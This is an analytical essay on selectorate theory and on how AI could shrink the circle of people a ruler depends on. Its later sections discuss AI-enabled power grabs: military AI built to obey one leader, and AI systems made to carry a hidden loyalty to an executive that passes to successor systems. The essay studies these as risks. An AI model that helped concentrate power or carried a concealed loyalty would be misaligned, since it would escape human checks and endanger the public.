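Regimes show a different pattern from rulers. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises *Who Rules?* (2025), a study based on the experts' data. The study finds that regimes with larger support coalitions last longer, even among autocracies. Regimes supported by a wider variety of social groups also last longer. An otherwise average regime has about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the next year if one social group supports it, and less than 4 per cent if ten or more do.

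Longer-lived regimes and shorter-lived rulers are easy to reconcile in a democracy, where voters replace the leader every few years under the same rules. Among autocracies, the important question is how regimes end. A larger coalition makes a popular uprising less likely, but the study finds no such effect for military coups or for self-coups, in which a ruler overthrows the regime's own rules. Kiflemariam and Knutsen nevertheless list greater vulnerability to elite defection and coups among their main points about narrow coalitions. Their own result on coups gives this claim little support, and it gives none to the loyalty norm, which predicts fewer coups under narrow coalitions. Over the range of sizes that the experts could distinguish, size seems to make little difference to whether insiders turn on the ruler.

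### The dispute over what governments provide

Most of the statistical debate about selectorate theory has been about policy. The 2003 book reports that countries with larger coalitions have higher government spending, better public health and more civil liberties, even after controlling for how democratic they are. Clarke and Stone objected to how the book controlled for democracy.

Countries with large coalitions also tend to be democratic, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two. The usual way is to compare countries that are equally democratic but differ in W. The founders instead removed the part of the democracy score that W and S predicted, and controlled only for the rest. This attributes to W everything it shares with democracy. Clarke and Stone prove that it biases the estimate for W exactly as leaving democracy out would. In the founders' data on government spending,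 the coefficient on W is 7.76 whether they control for the rest of the democracy score or leave democracy out entirely.

The book treated income in the same way, which led to a large error in the results for national savings. By the book's method, going from the smallest coalition to the largest raises savings by 12.6 points. But richer countries save more and tend to have large coalitions, and the estimate for W included about 23 points of income's effect. It also included about 8 points of a negative effect due to democracy. Correcting both errors changes the coefficient on W to −2.6, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

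Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 coefficients from two chapters of the book, and 33 of them (47 per cent) no longer supported the original finding. In 28 cases the effect of W or W/S was no longer statistically significant, and in another five it was significant but had the opposite sign. Many of the surviving effects shrank. The book's estimate is that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, for example, which Clarke and Stone consider more than four times too high.

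In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and the theory's other founders accepted the criticism of their method but not their critics' conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than W. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

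The two sides get different results partly because they control for different things. Clarke and Stone control for a whole democracy score, which overlaps heavily with W. If needing many supporters is the main thing that makes a government democratic, this removes part of the effect they want to measure. Morrow and colleagues control only for the remaining elements of democracy. This avoids that problem, but it may attribute to W the effects of anything those elements don't capture, such as a free press. Given their reply, the claim about policy remains plausible, but in a weaker form than the book gave it.

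Only one of the disputed results bears directly on the cost of loyalty. According to the theory, a ruler with a large coalition must spend more to keep it. In the book, going from the smallest coalition to the largest raises government spending by 2.3 per cent of national income. In Clarke and Stone's corrected version, it lowers spending by 4.5 per cent. This reversal is weak evidence against the cost formula, because government spending doesn't measure what insiders receive. It includes schools and pensions, and leaves out the import licences and tolerated theft with which many autocrats reward their supporters.

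Neither side tested whether insiders defect, and Clarke and Stone did not re-examine the book's chapter on survival. (Ryan Kennedy retested the link between W, W/S and leaders' survival in 2009, and the course notes *Selectorate theory* set his critique for discussion.)

### Whether rulers keep their ministers

A ruler can become safer without the people around them becoming safer. Francois and colleagues recorded the name and post of every member of government listed in annual yearbooks for their 15 countries from 1960 to 2004. They then calculated how likely a minister was to lose office in each year under the same ruler, excluding those who left because the ruler fell. These figures measure insiders' tenure and do not show how loyal they were.

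In most of the countries, a minister's risk of dismissal rose with time in office, typically by about half between the first year and the fifth. In some countries it later dropped, so the few ministers who lasted that long became fairly safe.

In most jobs, employers get rid of unsuitable people early and the rest can relax. Francois and colleagues explain the different pattern among ministers by the danger that ministers pose. The longer a minister is in government, the more contacts she has who could help her stage a coup, so the ruler dismisses her before she has enough. If she survives this period, she may reach a "safe date", after which a secure post under an established ruler is worth more to her than a chance of leading a new and fragile regime. She then has no reason to attempt a coup, so the ruler has no reason to dismiss her.

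The estimates imply that ministers took less than two years on average to become dangerous in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Mobutu constantly reshuffled his government, and about three years in Cameroon. These figures come from fitting the model to the dates of dismissals, since nobody could observe the ministers' contacts. In the model, no minister ever gets to attempt a coup because the ruler always knows exactly how dangerous each one is, but real rulers sometimes find out too late.

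The rising risk of dismissal can raise the cost of loyalty. Suppose a minister has a 20 per cent chance of dismissal in her first year and a 30 per cent chance in her fifth. If she expected in each of those years that her current risk would continue, and a new leader would almost certainly drop her, the cost of her loyalty would rise from 280 to 370 out of a budget of 1,000.

Melnick and colleagues instead predict that rulers spend less over time, because in their model of gradual reshuffling the remaining insiders become safer and cheaper to keep. To test this, they added up measures of corruption, fairness in public services and freedom of assembly, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The total fell by about 0.05 between a ruler's first and tenth years, or 13 per cent of a standard deviation. By comparison, increasing the coalition score from 0.4 to 0.8 raised the total by about 0.34.

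The fall is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence that insiders feel safer. When Melnick and colleagues compared each ruler only with the same ruler's earlier years, the only policy results that remained significant were those for torture and restrictions on assembly. A ruler might also give less because insiders have lost the power to object, as in Svolik's account of dictators who gather power at their allies' expense. And the measures Melnick and colleagues used describe how the government treats the whole country, so they can't show what the inner circle received.

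Francois and colleagues considered weeding out as a rival explanation for their data, but their model fitted significantly worse when they added an extra risk of dismissal in a minister's first year. Slow learning is harder to rule out, because a ruler who needs several years to judge people might well dismiss more of them in year five than in year one. Francois and colleagues reject this too, because experienced rulers choose experienced ministers and new rulers choose newer ones. They argue that if rulers mainly wanted people they could judge, all rulers would prefer ministers with a long record.

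Francois and colleagues' evidence on dismissals is more direct than Melnick and colleagues' evidence on policy, so it seems wiser to expect a new insider's position to get worse before it gets better. The main doubt is whether ministers are insiders. A ruler can do without the sports minister, and the commander he depends on may not be in the cabinet. However, Francois and colleagues report that for senior ministers, including those in charge of defence and finance, the risk of dismissal rises more steeply and drops sooner.

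### Whether insiders desert a dying ruler

No large dataset records insiders' offers and refusals, so researchers look for events that should change their loyalty. Illness is useful because rulers do not choose it, and a dying ruler can't promise future rewards. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) test whether such rulers lose power more often. They observe whether the ruler stays in power and infer the insiders' loyalty from that.

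An approaching death should weaken a ruler much more if insiders can see it coming, so the researchers used obituaries to classify the deaths of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. Of 1,048 such leaders, 446 died of a chronic condition, such as cancer, which would have been hard to hide from close supporters. Others died of acute conditions, such as infections, that gave no warning.

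In the year they died of a chronic illness, rulers faced nearly four times the risk of removal that healthy rulers did. Dying in office did not count as removal. For rulers who died of other natural causes, the risk that year was about two and a half times as high as for healthy rulers. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the second figure is puzzling, since insiders could not have acted on an illness they did not foresee. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the two kinds of illness have different effects.

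The puzzle is greater for coups and revolts alone, because disloyal insiders should matter most there. Yet the two kinds of illness have almost exactly the same estimated effect, a little under a threefold increase. Neither effect is quite statistically significant, and there were only 186 of these removals. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also treated every leader who was killed as healthy, which makes an effect harder to find. On the other hand, losing power may itself shorten a ruler's life, through prison, exile or worse medical care. Deposed rulers would then look as if they had already been close to death, whatever they died of.

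The estimates don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the effect of illness is especially strong where coalitions are small. The estimated difference between large and small coalitions is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.97. The data are therefore compatible with a large difference in either direction or with none, in which case voters would be as unwilling as generals to keep a sick leader.

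The study's evidence on economic growth helps the theory more. Growth was about two percentage points higher in the year that a chronically ill ruler died, whereas it should have slowed as death approached if sick rulers fell because they governed badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that such rulers spend more to keep their supporters, as the cost formula implies when the future becomes less certain. Incompetence is a hard way to explain this result, although growth is a very indirect measure of what a ruler pays a handful of insiders.

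### What the data can say about very small groups

None of these datasets separates a ruling group of five from one of five thousand. In the 2018 study, 310 leaders have a W score of 0, and some of them may have depended on only a few people, but the score doesn't show which. The experts' lowest category is broader still. Extending a trend from these data to a group of three means assuming that it continues through a range where nobody has measured it.

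The prediction might not hold for very small coalitions. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues, against selectorate theory, that insiders can restrain a dictator only when there are few of them, because larger groups struggle to coordinate when their interests conflict. If so, a ruler could be in more danger from five insiders than from fifty, even if all were equally replaceable. The finding that coalition size has no clear effect on coups can't settle this, since it comes mostly from comparing coalitions of thousands with coalitions of millions.

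Francois and colleagues came closest to studying small groups because they followed individual members of African cabinets by name. But the ruler appoints cabinet members and can dismiss them. Their fates are a reasonable guide to the prospects of insiders whose power comes from their posts, but a poor guide to those of three partners who each have their own army. The bargaining experiment by Ke and colleagues is more relevant to such partners than any of the survival statistics.

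Lists of national leaders also leave out every group that fell apart before taking power. A plot that collapsed in mutual suspicion a week before the coup never produced a ruler, so it can't lower the average. The record therefore overstates how well small groups hold together, at least for anyone who wants to know whether a group of plotters will succeed in taking power.

A proper test would be laborious but possible. If small groups with many possible replacements broke up at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and groups with few replacements at 20 per cent, a researcher would need about 200 years of observation in total for each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. That would take roughly 20 groups of the first kind and 40 of the second. For each group, the researcher would have to identify the people whose departure would have brought it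 down, list who could have replaced them, and record who defected, who was purged and when.

An observer judging a particular group of five can start from the 2018 study's figures for the smallest coalitions. Half of those rulers lost power within about two years and five months, but many of the others stayed for a decade or more. Nearly half of all these rulers fell to a coup, a revolt or something similar. The figures combine rulers whose insiders were easy to replace with rulers whose insiders were not, so what the observer can learn about the five people should count for more than the average.

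## Applying the theory before, during and after a seizure of power

Data on how long rulers survive start when a ruler takes office, so they leave out the plotting stage, when a small group has the least to hold it together. Selectorate theory explains why people who live well under a ruler stay loyal. Plotters have no income from power to share yet and no places in a new government to lose. In the theory, insiders stay with a ruler partly because a challenger may drop his supporters once he wins. Plotters have the same reason to distrust their own leader.

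Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues distinguish the "transition coalition" that brings a challenger to power from the long-term coalition he picks afterwards. In their model, each helper's chance of a place in the long-term coalition is only W/S. The challenger can't be sure of his helpers either, because they can't promise to keep supporting him once they learn how much they like him.

### One helper's choice

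Suppose a commander is one of a ruler's ten insiders. The ruler has 1,000 to spend each period and pays her 12, a little more than the minimum. With a discount factor of 0.9, her place is worth 120 today. Plotters against the ruler can't succeed without her. Their leader promises her 100 in the first period, a tenth of the whole budget, and 12 in each later period if he keeps her in his coalition. If the plot fails, she gets nothing.

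If a thousand people could fill the ten places, she has a 1 in 100 chance of a lasting one. Joining is then worth only about 101, even if the plot is certain to succeed, so she refuses. To change her mind, she would need much better odds of staying on:

| Chance that the plot succeeds | Chance of a lasting place she needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 60% | 93% |
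| 50% | No chance is high enough |

At even odds of success, joining is worth only 104 to her even with a guaranteed place.

She may also doubt that she will receive the first 100, since plotters have no treasury until they have won. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will pay, she needs a 65 per cent chance of a lasting place even in a plot that can't fail.

This distrust deters members of the ruler's coalition much more than outsiders. An officer outside the coalition has no income from the ruler to lose. She still risks punishment if the plot fails, but a single payment may be enough to tempt her, even if she expects the new ruler to drop her afterwards. A plot can therefore recruit mostly outsiders, though it still needs enough insiders to bring the ruler down.

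An insider's distrust of the challenger also stops protecting the ruler once she thinks the plot might succeed without her. Suppose she puts its chances at 60 per cent if she stays out and 80 per cent if she joins. Staying loyal is now worth only about 49 to her, because the ruler who values her will probably be gone. Joining is worth about 81, even with only a 1 in 100 chance that the challenger will keep her, so she joins.

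Before a seizure, the theory supports a version of the fragmentation argument in which the plot never attracts the insiders it needs, or loses one to a ruler who can reward her at once for reporting it. But this holds only if insiders expect the plot to fail without them and have no better reason than W/S to trust its leader.

### Why helpers might trust a plot's leader

A contender for power can also recruit with the help of a council like the one in Myerson's model, whose members can all abandon a leader who cheats one of them. In the full model, captains bring troops to a leader fighting for an island's revenue, and the winner then faces new challengers at random intervals.

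The threat of desertion works only because the winner will need his captains again. Suppose the island yields 100 a year, each battle costs a captain 10, everyone discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, and rivals have forces as large as the leader's. If a challenger arrives every five years on average, a captain will fight for an income of 5 a year, and the leader can credibly promise this to as many as eight captains. With nine, he would do better to keep all the revenue until the next challenger defeated him. If a challenger came only once in a thousand years, the leader couldn't make a credible promise to even one captain. Members of a plot therefore have the most reason to distrust their leader when success would put him beyond all future challenge.

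Captains who can't see how the leader treats the others may want money in advance, as a sign that he has not hired more people than he means to keep. In this example, the advance for a captain paid 5 a year is 25, or five years' pay. A sitting ruler can take this money from the treasury, but plotters would have to find it elsewhere.

Myerson finds that egalitarian norms make recruiting supporters more expensive for an oligarchy, which leaves it weaker than a monarchy. A few equal partners may therefore be worse at recruiting than a single leader whose supporters can hold him to account.

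### The first years in power

In the 2002 model, a new ruler reshuffles his coalition once, as soon as he takes office, whereas in the model by Melnick and colleagues he reshuffles it gradually. On his way up, he accepts help from anyone who offers it. Once in office, he keeps telling each supporter that he likes them until he replaces them, and they do whatever they think will please him, so he is slow to find out whom he can trust.

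In each period, the ruler has a chance d of spotting any given member he would rather replace. If a is the share of people he likes at the start, the share of his coalition he likes after t periods is a/(a + (1 − a)(1 − d)^t). A member's risk of losing her place in the next reshuffle is d times the share he doesn't like. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, use the same learning rule and set a equal to W/S, because a ruler who needs few supporters can be choosy.

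This rule can be combined with the earlier formula for the cost of loyalty. The purge risk, ρ, now falls over time. A rival who took over would have to start learning from scratch, so a defector's chance of keeping her place under him, q, is one minus the purge risk in a ruler's first period. With ten insiders, d = 0.3, a budget of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, the results are:

| Periods since the takeover | Purge risk if S = 20 | Cost of loyalty if S = 20 | Purge risk if S = 1,000 | Cost of loyalty if S = 1,000 |
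|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1,000 | 30% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4% | 591 | 28% | 966 |
| 10 | 1% | 457 | 22% | 814 |
| 20 | Near 0 | 426 | 2% | 326 |

At first, a new ruler has no advantage over a rival who knows just as little about his supporters, so he has to spend the whole budget and has nothing left for a crisis. If he has twenty candidates for his coalition, he likes half of them and soon replaces the rest, but if he has a thousand, he likes only one in a hundred. He then keeps replacing people for years, and the members of his coalition have good reason to fear being replaced.

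In the long run, a larger selectorate lets the ruler keep insiders loyal with smaller rewards, because an insider who has kept her place for twenty periods would have to go through those dangerous early years again under anyone else. In the basic theory, a large pool of replacements helps the ruler, but here it hurts the ruler in the early years and helps only later.

(Neither cost falls as low as the 100 of the 2002 model, because a defector would probably keep her place for at least a short time under a ruler who learns slowly.)

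The table is for a ruler whose supporters are strangers to him, so it overstates the early danger for people who have worked together for decades and done much of the sorting before they take power. It is closer to the case of a leader who recruits widely in the last weeks before a takeover.

### What happens to the people who helped

New rulers often turn on their helpers. Melnick and colleagues give the example of Fidel Castro, who appointed 21 ministers after his victory in 1959. Two had left office by the end of the year, and he replaced four more in 1960. Several of his closest associates from the revolution were soon executed.

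Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, followed 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through coups between 1948 and 2000. They counted members as purged only if the dictator expelled them from the ruling body and they lost all their other powerful posts. By this definition, dictators purged 31 members. They purged about 16 per cent of those who had played a leading part in the coup (15 of 91), compared with 8 per cent of the others.

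The difference was greatest among members with a background in the armed forces or security services. Dictators purged 17 per cent of those who had helped lead the coup, but only 3.5 per cent of those who had not. Goldring and Matthews suggest that a dictator needs people with this background to deal with threats from outside, but has more to fear from those who have already overthrown one ruler.

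Even so, five out of six leading plotters escaped a purge, a much better record than W/S would usually predict. This figure probably overstates their prospects. The data exclude helpers who never got a seat on the ruling body, and neither demotion nor the fall of the whole government counts as a purge. Some of the bodies also had little time to purge anyone. Guatemala's 1954 junta, for example, is in the sample for two days.

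Partners in a coup can fall out without losing control of the state, as happened in Iraq. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Salih Ammash and Hardan al-Tikriti led the coup of July 1968 and took the most powerful posts. Within a few years, al-Bakr had driven al-Tikriti into exile and sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador. Al-Bakr stayed in office until 1979, when Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup, forced him out.

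Quarrels are therefore likely soon after a seizure, as the fragmentation argument predicts, because that is when everyone is least sure of their place. To conclude that the group will lose power, one also has to show that the victims can hit back. Sudduth found that rulers tend to act against people at times when those people can't retaliate.

### Rulers who came by coup and rulers who stayed on

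If new rulers are in danger because they don't yet know their supporters, a ruler who breaks the rules after years in office should be safer than one who has just arrived. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu, 2024) provides a rough test by comparing 141 leaders who took office after coups with 72 incumbents who used illegitimate means to stay on, such as manipulating a court or a parliamentary vote.

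| | Took office after a coup | Extended their own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 141 | 72 |
| Average time in power | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| Forced out | 70 | 28 |

For leaders who extended their own rule, this comparison counts only the years after their original legal term ran out. Xi Jinping took power in 2013, but his count begins in 2023. The 10.8 years therefore exclude the time these leaders had already spent getting to know their supporters.

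Zhu also controls for income, growth, population, political violence, the level of democracy and the leader's age. Leaders who took office after a coup were still about 2.4 times as likely to be forced out at any given time, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 4.

The comparison favours leaders who extended their own rule. Zhu counts an extension as successful only if it lasts at least six months, whereas the standard test for a coup is seven days. Any coup leader in the sample who fell in the second month therefore counts as an early failure, while a president who fell two months after overstaying is left out. Zhu also compiled the data on extensions, and other researchers might classify some of the cases differently.

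Slow learning is also not the only explanation. Zhu attributes the difference to the appearance of legality, greater certainty about who will rule, and less upheaval in the government. If learning were the main reason, the gap in risk should start wide and narrow as coup leaders get to know their own supporters. Coup leaders do fall at a high rate early on, but Zhu's preferred model shows no strong sign that the gap changes over time. The study is fairly good evidence that coup leaders fall sooner, but much weaker evidence about the reason.

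Taking power by force can make a new ruler safer. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, classified how leaders of dictatorships enter and leave office. Leaders who forcibly overthrew the whole previous regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who came to power in an irregular reshuffle within the existing regime. Sudduth and Bell argue that an open victory shows everyone how strong the new ruler's coalition is, which deters rivals. This protection fades as allegiances shift.

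This doesn't contradict Zhu, who compares newcomers with rulers already in office, while Sudduth and Bell compare different kinds of newcomer. It does mean that an average across leaders who entered by coup is a poor guide to any one group of them. But a show of strength mainly deters outsiders. Sudduth and Bell expect it to do little against colleagues who want to reshuffle the leadership, and the fragmentation argument concerns those colleagues.

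### Narrowing a coalition from the inside

A sitting ruler who wants to depend on fewer people has a treasury, known supporters and the habit of obedience, all of which outsiders lack. The habit of obedience may matter most, because an official who carries on as usual helps the sitting ruler, whereas outsiders need her to break with the government and risk punishment. The commander in the earlier example would have to act whether the aim was to bring a plot to power or to stop a head of government from staying on.

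The ruler still has to overcome resistance from the insiders who will lose their places. In the earlier example, cutting the coalition from ten to five raised the remaining insiders' pay from 18.2 to 25.8. But if nobody knows which five the ruler will keep, each of the ten has an even chance of getting 25.8. That averages 12.9, which is less than the 18.2 they get now, so all ten have reason to resist.

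For this reason, the fragmentation argument is most likely to apply to a sitting ruler after insiders learn of the plan but before they know who is safe. A ruler with long experience of the insiders can shorten this period by making clear whom the new arrangement will include. An outsider who has just taken power may not know whom it will include.

A democratic head of government who tries to seize power starts ahead of an outsider but can't count on the loyalty that an established autocrat enjoys. The leader's present winning coalition consists of millions of voters, while a much narrower regime would depend on officers and officials who aren't yet its insiders. They have the same reason to doubt the leader's promises as they would any challenger's, since they can't be sure who will keep a place later. Years in office may have shown the leader which ministers are loyal without showing which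 generals would be.

### Once the circle has settled

After enough reshuffles, the insiders who remain can expect to stay, and the loyalty norm applies in full. Backing a challenger would make their places uncertain again. Valenzuela Correa and Smith argue that this lets an established autocrat take risks that could ruin a new one. Saddam Hussein had been in power for more than ten years when US-led forces drove his army out of Kuwait, yet his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

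Researchers tested the idea on military disputes involving 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New leaders with small and large coalitions were about equally unlikely to get into a dispute. The likelihood rose with time in office for autocrats and fell slightly for democratic leaders, and this pattern was clearest for disputes the leaders started themselves. The result fits the idea that autocrats become more secure, but the evidence is indirect because an old ruler might also start disputes because nobody dares to give him bad news.

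Managing an established circle may be less dramatic than the word "purge" suggests. Baturo and Olar (2026) measured dismissals and reshuffles in autocratic regimes and communist Politburos. They conclude that autocrats survive by managing elites in more mundane ways than conflict-centred accounts imply. Regular replacement of ministers is therefore a poor sign of approaching collapse.

Two versions of the fragmentation argument still apply at this stage. One concerns partners who have power of their own. The ruler can't replace them, so the loyalty norm doesn't bind them. Whether they split depends on whether any of them could remove the others and trust whoever was left. In the survival data, the risk of a coup or revolt hardly fell over ten years for rulers with the smallest coalitions, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

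Loyalty also weakens as a ruler's death approaches, and a successor who doesn't know the circle well then puts it back in the top row of the table, where loyalty costs the whole budget. A trusted heir can reduce the danger but may not remove it. Isabel Perón, Juan Perón's wife, vice-president and chosen successor, lost power in a coup less than two years after taking over from him. Kim Jong Un kept power in North Korea after removing the uncle who had helped him succeed his father.

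## Working out what AI does to the number and loyalty of insiders

All the rulers described so far depended on people who could refuse to obey them. Forethought argues that AI could end this dependence. Soldiers' and officials' reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on leaders. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs and everyone else's, using robots for physical work, and a leader could have it built to obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, since the ruler could replace strikers with machines. A coup leader who began with human allies could later replace even the closest of them.

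MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) share this concern. Their list of "grand challenges" from very rapid AI progress, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, includes mechanisms that concentrate power, separately from a takeover by AI itself.

Some governments say they want to replace officials with AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), a summary of an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*, gives two examples. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are only announcements, and a ministry can automate half its work without making any powerful person unnecessary.

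In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It is one writer's judgement, which combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide.

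Most of the 23 per cent comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. nonplus thinks the two most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8 per cent, mainly because governments would probably notice a company growing too powerful and could stop it.

"Fewer than 25 people" could describe either one ruler with twenty dependants or twenty partners who each control their own AI systems, so it is not an estimate of W. The loyalty norm would bind the dependants but not the partners. The head of government and the company leader look more like partners. Each has something the other lacks, so whether they stay together depends mainly on whether either could get rid of the other.

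### Which replacements reduce W

AI reduces W only when it replaces somebody whose support the ruler needed. If a regiment already follows its colonel anywhere, replacing the soldiers with robots that obey the colonel does not change W. The colonel may become more dangerous to the ruler, since no soldier is left who might refuse to march on the palace. W falls if the robots obey the ruler directly and the ruler can do without the colonel.

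The chain of command matters more than the number of people machines replace. Forethought imagines a head of state who insists, as commander-in-chief, that military AI should obey his orders, while the designers never settle what it should do when those orders are illegal. This matters even if the army is only partly automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening. A person who could seize power with machines alone would also avoid the distrust that makes human plotters hard to recruit.

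The same distinction applies to the secret police. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how the East German Stasi, towards the end of the regime, used around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could do much of the work at a fraction of the cost. But the regime could have spared almost any one of those informants. Although replacing them all would have cut its payroll enormously, it would hardly have reduced its W unless it also allowed the leadership to dispense with the men who ran the service.

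A ruler can also underestimate W. Forethought warns that a company executive could have AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to their successors until the army was using such systems. A ruler who relied on them would think W was zero when it was one, because he would unknowingly need the executive's continued support.

Two of Forethought's recommendations to governments work by keeping the winning coalition (W) from shrinking. It wants armies to buy AI systems from several independent suppliers and no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Anyone who tried to seize power would then still have to persuade other people.

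### What loyalty costs once the coalition has shrunk

Suppose a ruler starts with 1,000 insiders drawn from a selectorate of a million, and AI then makes all but five of them unnecessary. With a budget of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, the basic formula gives these costs:

| Situation | W | S | Total cost of loyalty | Each insider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
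| AI cuts only W | 5 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 |
| The usable pool falls to 20 | 5 | 20 | 129 | 25.8 |
| The usable pool falls to 10 | 5 | 10 | 182 | 36.4 |

Shrinking a coalition whose members are already easy to replace saves the ruler almost nothing. If it shrinks from a thousand members to five, the five divide what the thousand used to divide, so each receives two hundred times as much.

In the last two rows, the ruler has the same five insiders but pays more because each has a better chance of being useful to a successor. When only ten people could do the five jobs, a defector has an even chance of keeping her place. The model's prediction about AI therefore depends on whether S shrinks along with W. If S stays large, the ruler has a tiny coalition that is as loyal as the old one and no more expensive, but if S shrinks too, the ruling group starts to resemble a junta.

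(The formula stops working when S falls below nine, since five is then more than half of the selectorate and the ruler can survive by blocking a challenger instead.)

Even in the last row, the ruler keeps 818 out of 1,000, so a smaller pool alone would not bring the regime down. A richer economy would not change the proportions either. If AI made the budget ten times as large, a challenger could promise ten times as much, so the cost of loyalty would also rise tenfold.

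S could rise or fall, depending on what the remaining jobs require. Rulers have traditionally had to choose between loyal subordinates and capable ones, because the general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. Gunitsky points out that AI could remove this trade-off by supplying the competence. A minister who only has to pass on the ruler's wishes to a very capable AI needs no special talent, so almost anyone could take the job. AI would then reduce W while leaving S unchanged or even increasing it.

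Other changes would shrink the pool. A ministry that stops employing junior officials also stops training senior ones, so in twenty years there may be few people who understand the work well enough to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states and economies have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part, and that competition will push decision-makers to hand more and more of this work to AI, even if nobody is trying to seize power. Citizens might keep the right to vote but no longer have anything that a ruler or a challenger needed. The official size of S would then stay in the millions while the number of usable replacements fell.

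### Engineers who are hard to replace

Gunitsky and Schneier expect the remaining jobs to require rare skills. They think AI systems need a small staff to build, maintain and retrain them, and that the ruler can't judge whether these people are doing the work properly. A dictator who automates the state to escape unreliable subordinates therefore comes to depend on a smaller group whose work is harder to check. Gunitsky and Schneier call this group the "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes abandoned them for a rival. The engineers can influence what the ruler sees, and could fail him when he badly needs them.

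Their evidence that regimes already recognise this dependence comes from Russia. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government let technology workers defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It gave IT workers full waivers when it ordered mobilisation seven months later. Gunitsky's explanation is that a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need and can't train new ones quickly, so it has to hold on to all of them.

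A simpler explanation is that banks, telephone networks and arms factories also need programmers, and any government at war would want to keep them. The concessions show that Russia considered these workers hard to replace, but are much weaker evidence that a few of them could decide who rules.

If a handful could, their scarcity would be the smaller part of the ruler's problem. The table above assumes that a challenger has to assemble five backers of his own. Suppose instead that any one of five engineers could bring the ruler down by leaving. As with the junta earlier, this multiplies the cost of loyalty by five:

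| People who could do the five jobs | Challenger needs five backers | One defection is enough | One defection is enough, but the ruler can pay for spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 182 | 909 | 631 |
| 20 | 129 | 645 | About 300 |

The last column uses the number of spares that costs the ruler least, which is two with ten candidates and four with twenty. Spares help only if they can immediately replace any of the five. If they can, doubling the pool from ten to twenty saves the ruler more than 300 a period, so the ruler would have good reason to pay for mortgages and draft waivers for people who might never work on the important systems.

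With ten candidates and no spares, the ruler has 91 left over and could hardly survive a bad year. Among the cases where rulers with AI still need people, this one best supports the fragmentation argument. It requires a system that one engineer could disable and nobody else could quickly repair, which a ruler worried about loyalty would try hard not to build.

Gunitsky's case also depends on how capable AI becomes. He says AI systems won't run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", but adds that a prominent AI researcher he spoke to was convinced they soon would. Forethought has in mind AI that outperforms top human experts, including at developing AI, and such systems could do the engineers' work too. The two arguments fit different stages of the same process, in which a ruler might first come to depend on a few engineers and later need none.

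### Suppliers abroad

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so Gunitsky expects them to rent it. The supplier's government can cut off access to rented AI. The Emirates' flagship project is a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate under American law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

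A supplier belongs in W if the ruler would fall without its service. But it is an unusual insider, because a new ruler would probably need the same service and have little reason to change suppliers. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of keeping the contract after a change of ruler. If the ruler has five insiders and can pay each a different amount, the supplier costs 105 a period, while each of the four easily replaceable insiders costs 20. The supplier also earns money elsewhere, and it may care more about good relations with its own government than about anything the ruler can pay.

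Rulers have, however, hired foreign guards for centuries because they thought foreigners were less likely to join a coup. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts. A foreign guard usually has no following in the country and can't easily rule it. The same is true of an AI company, so it would probably make a poor challenger, but it could still leave a ruler helpless against someone else's challenge.

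A ruler could reduce this risk by renting from two suppliers in rival countries, provided that either could run the whole system. If each ran half of it, two foreign governments could each bring the ruler down.

### Insiders who see their replacement coming

In the basic model, insiders are safe partly because replacing them with outsiders would save the ruler nothing. A machine that obeys takes no pay or bribes, so insiders lose this protection.

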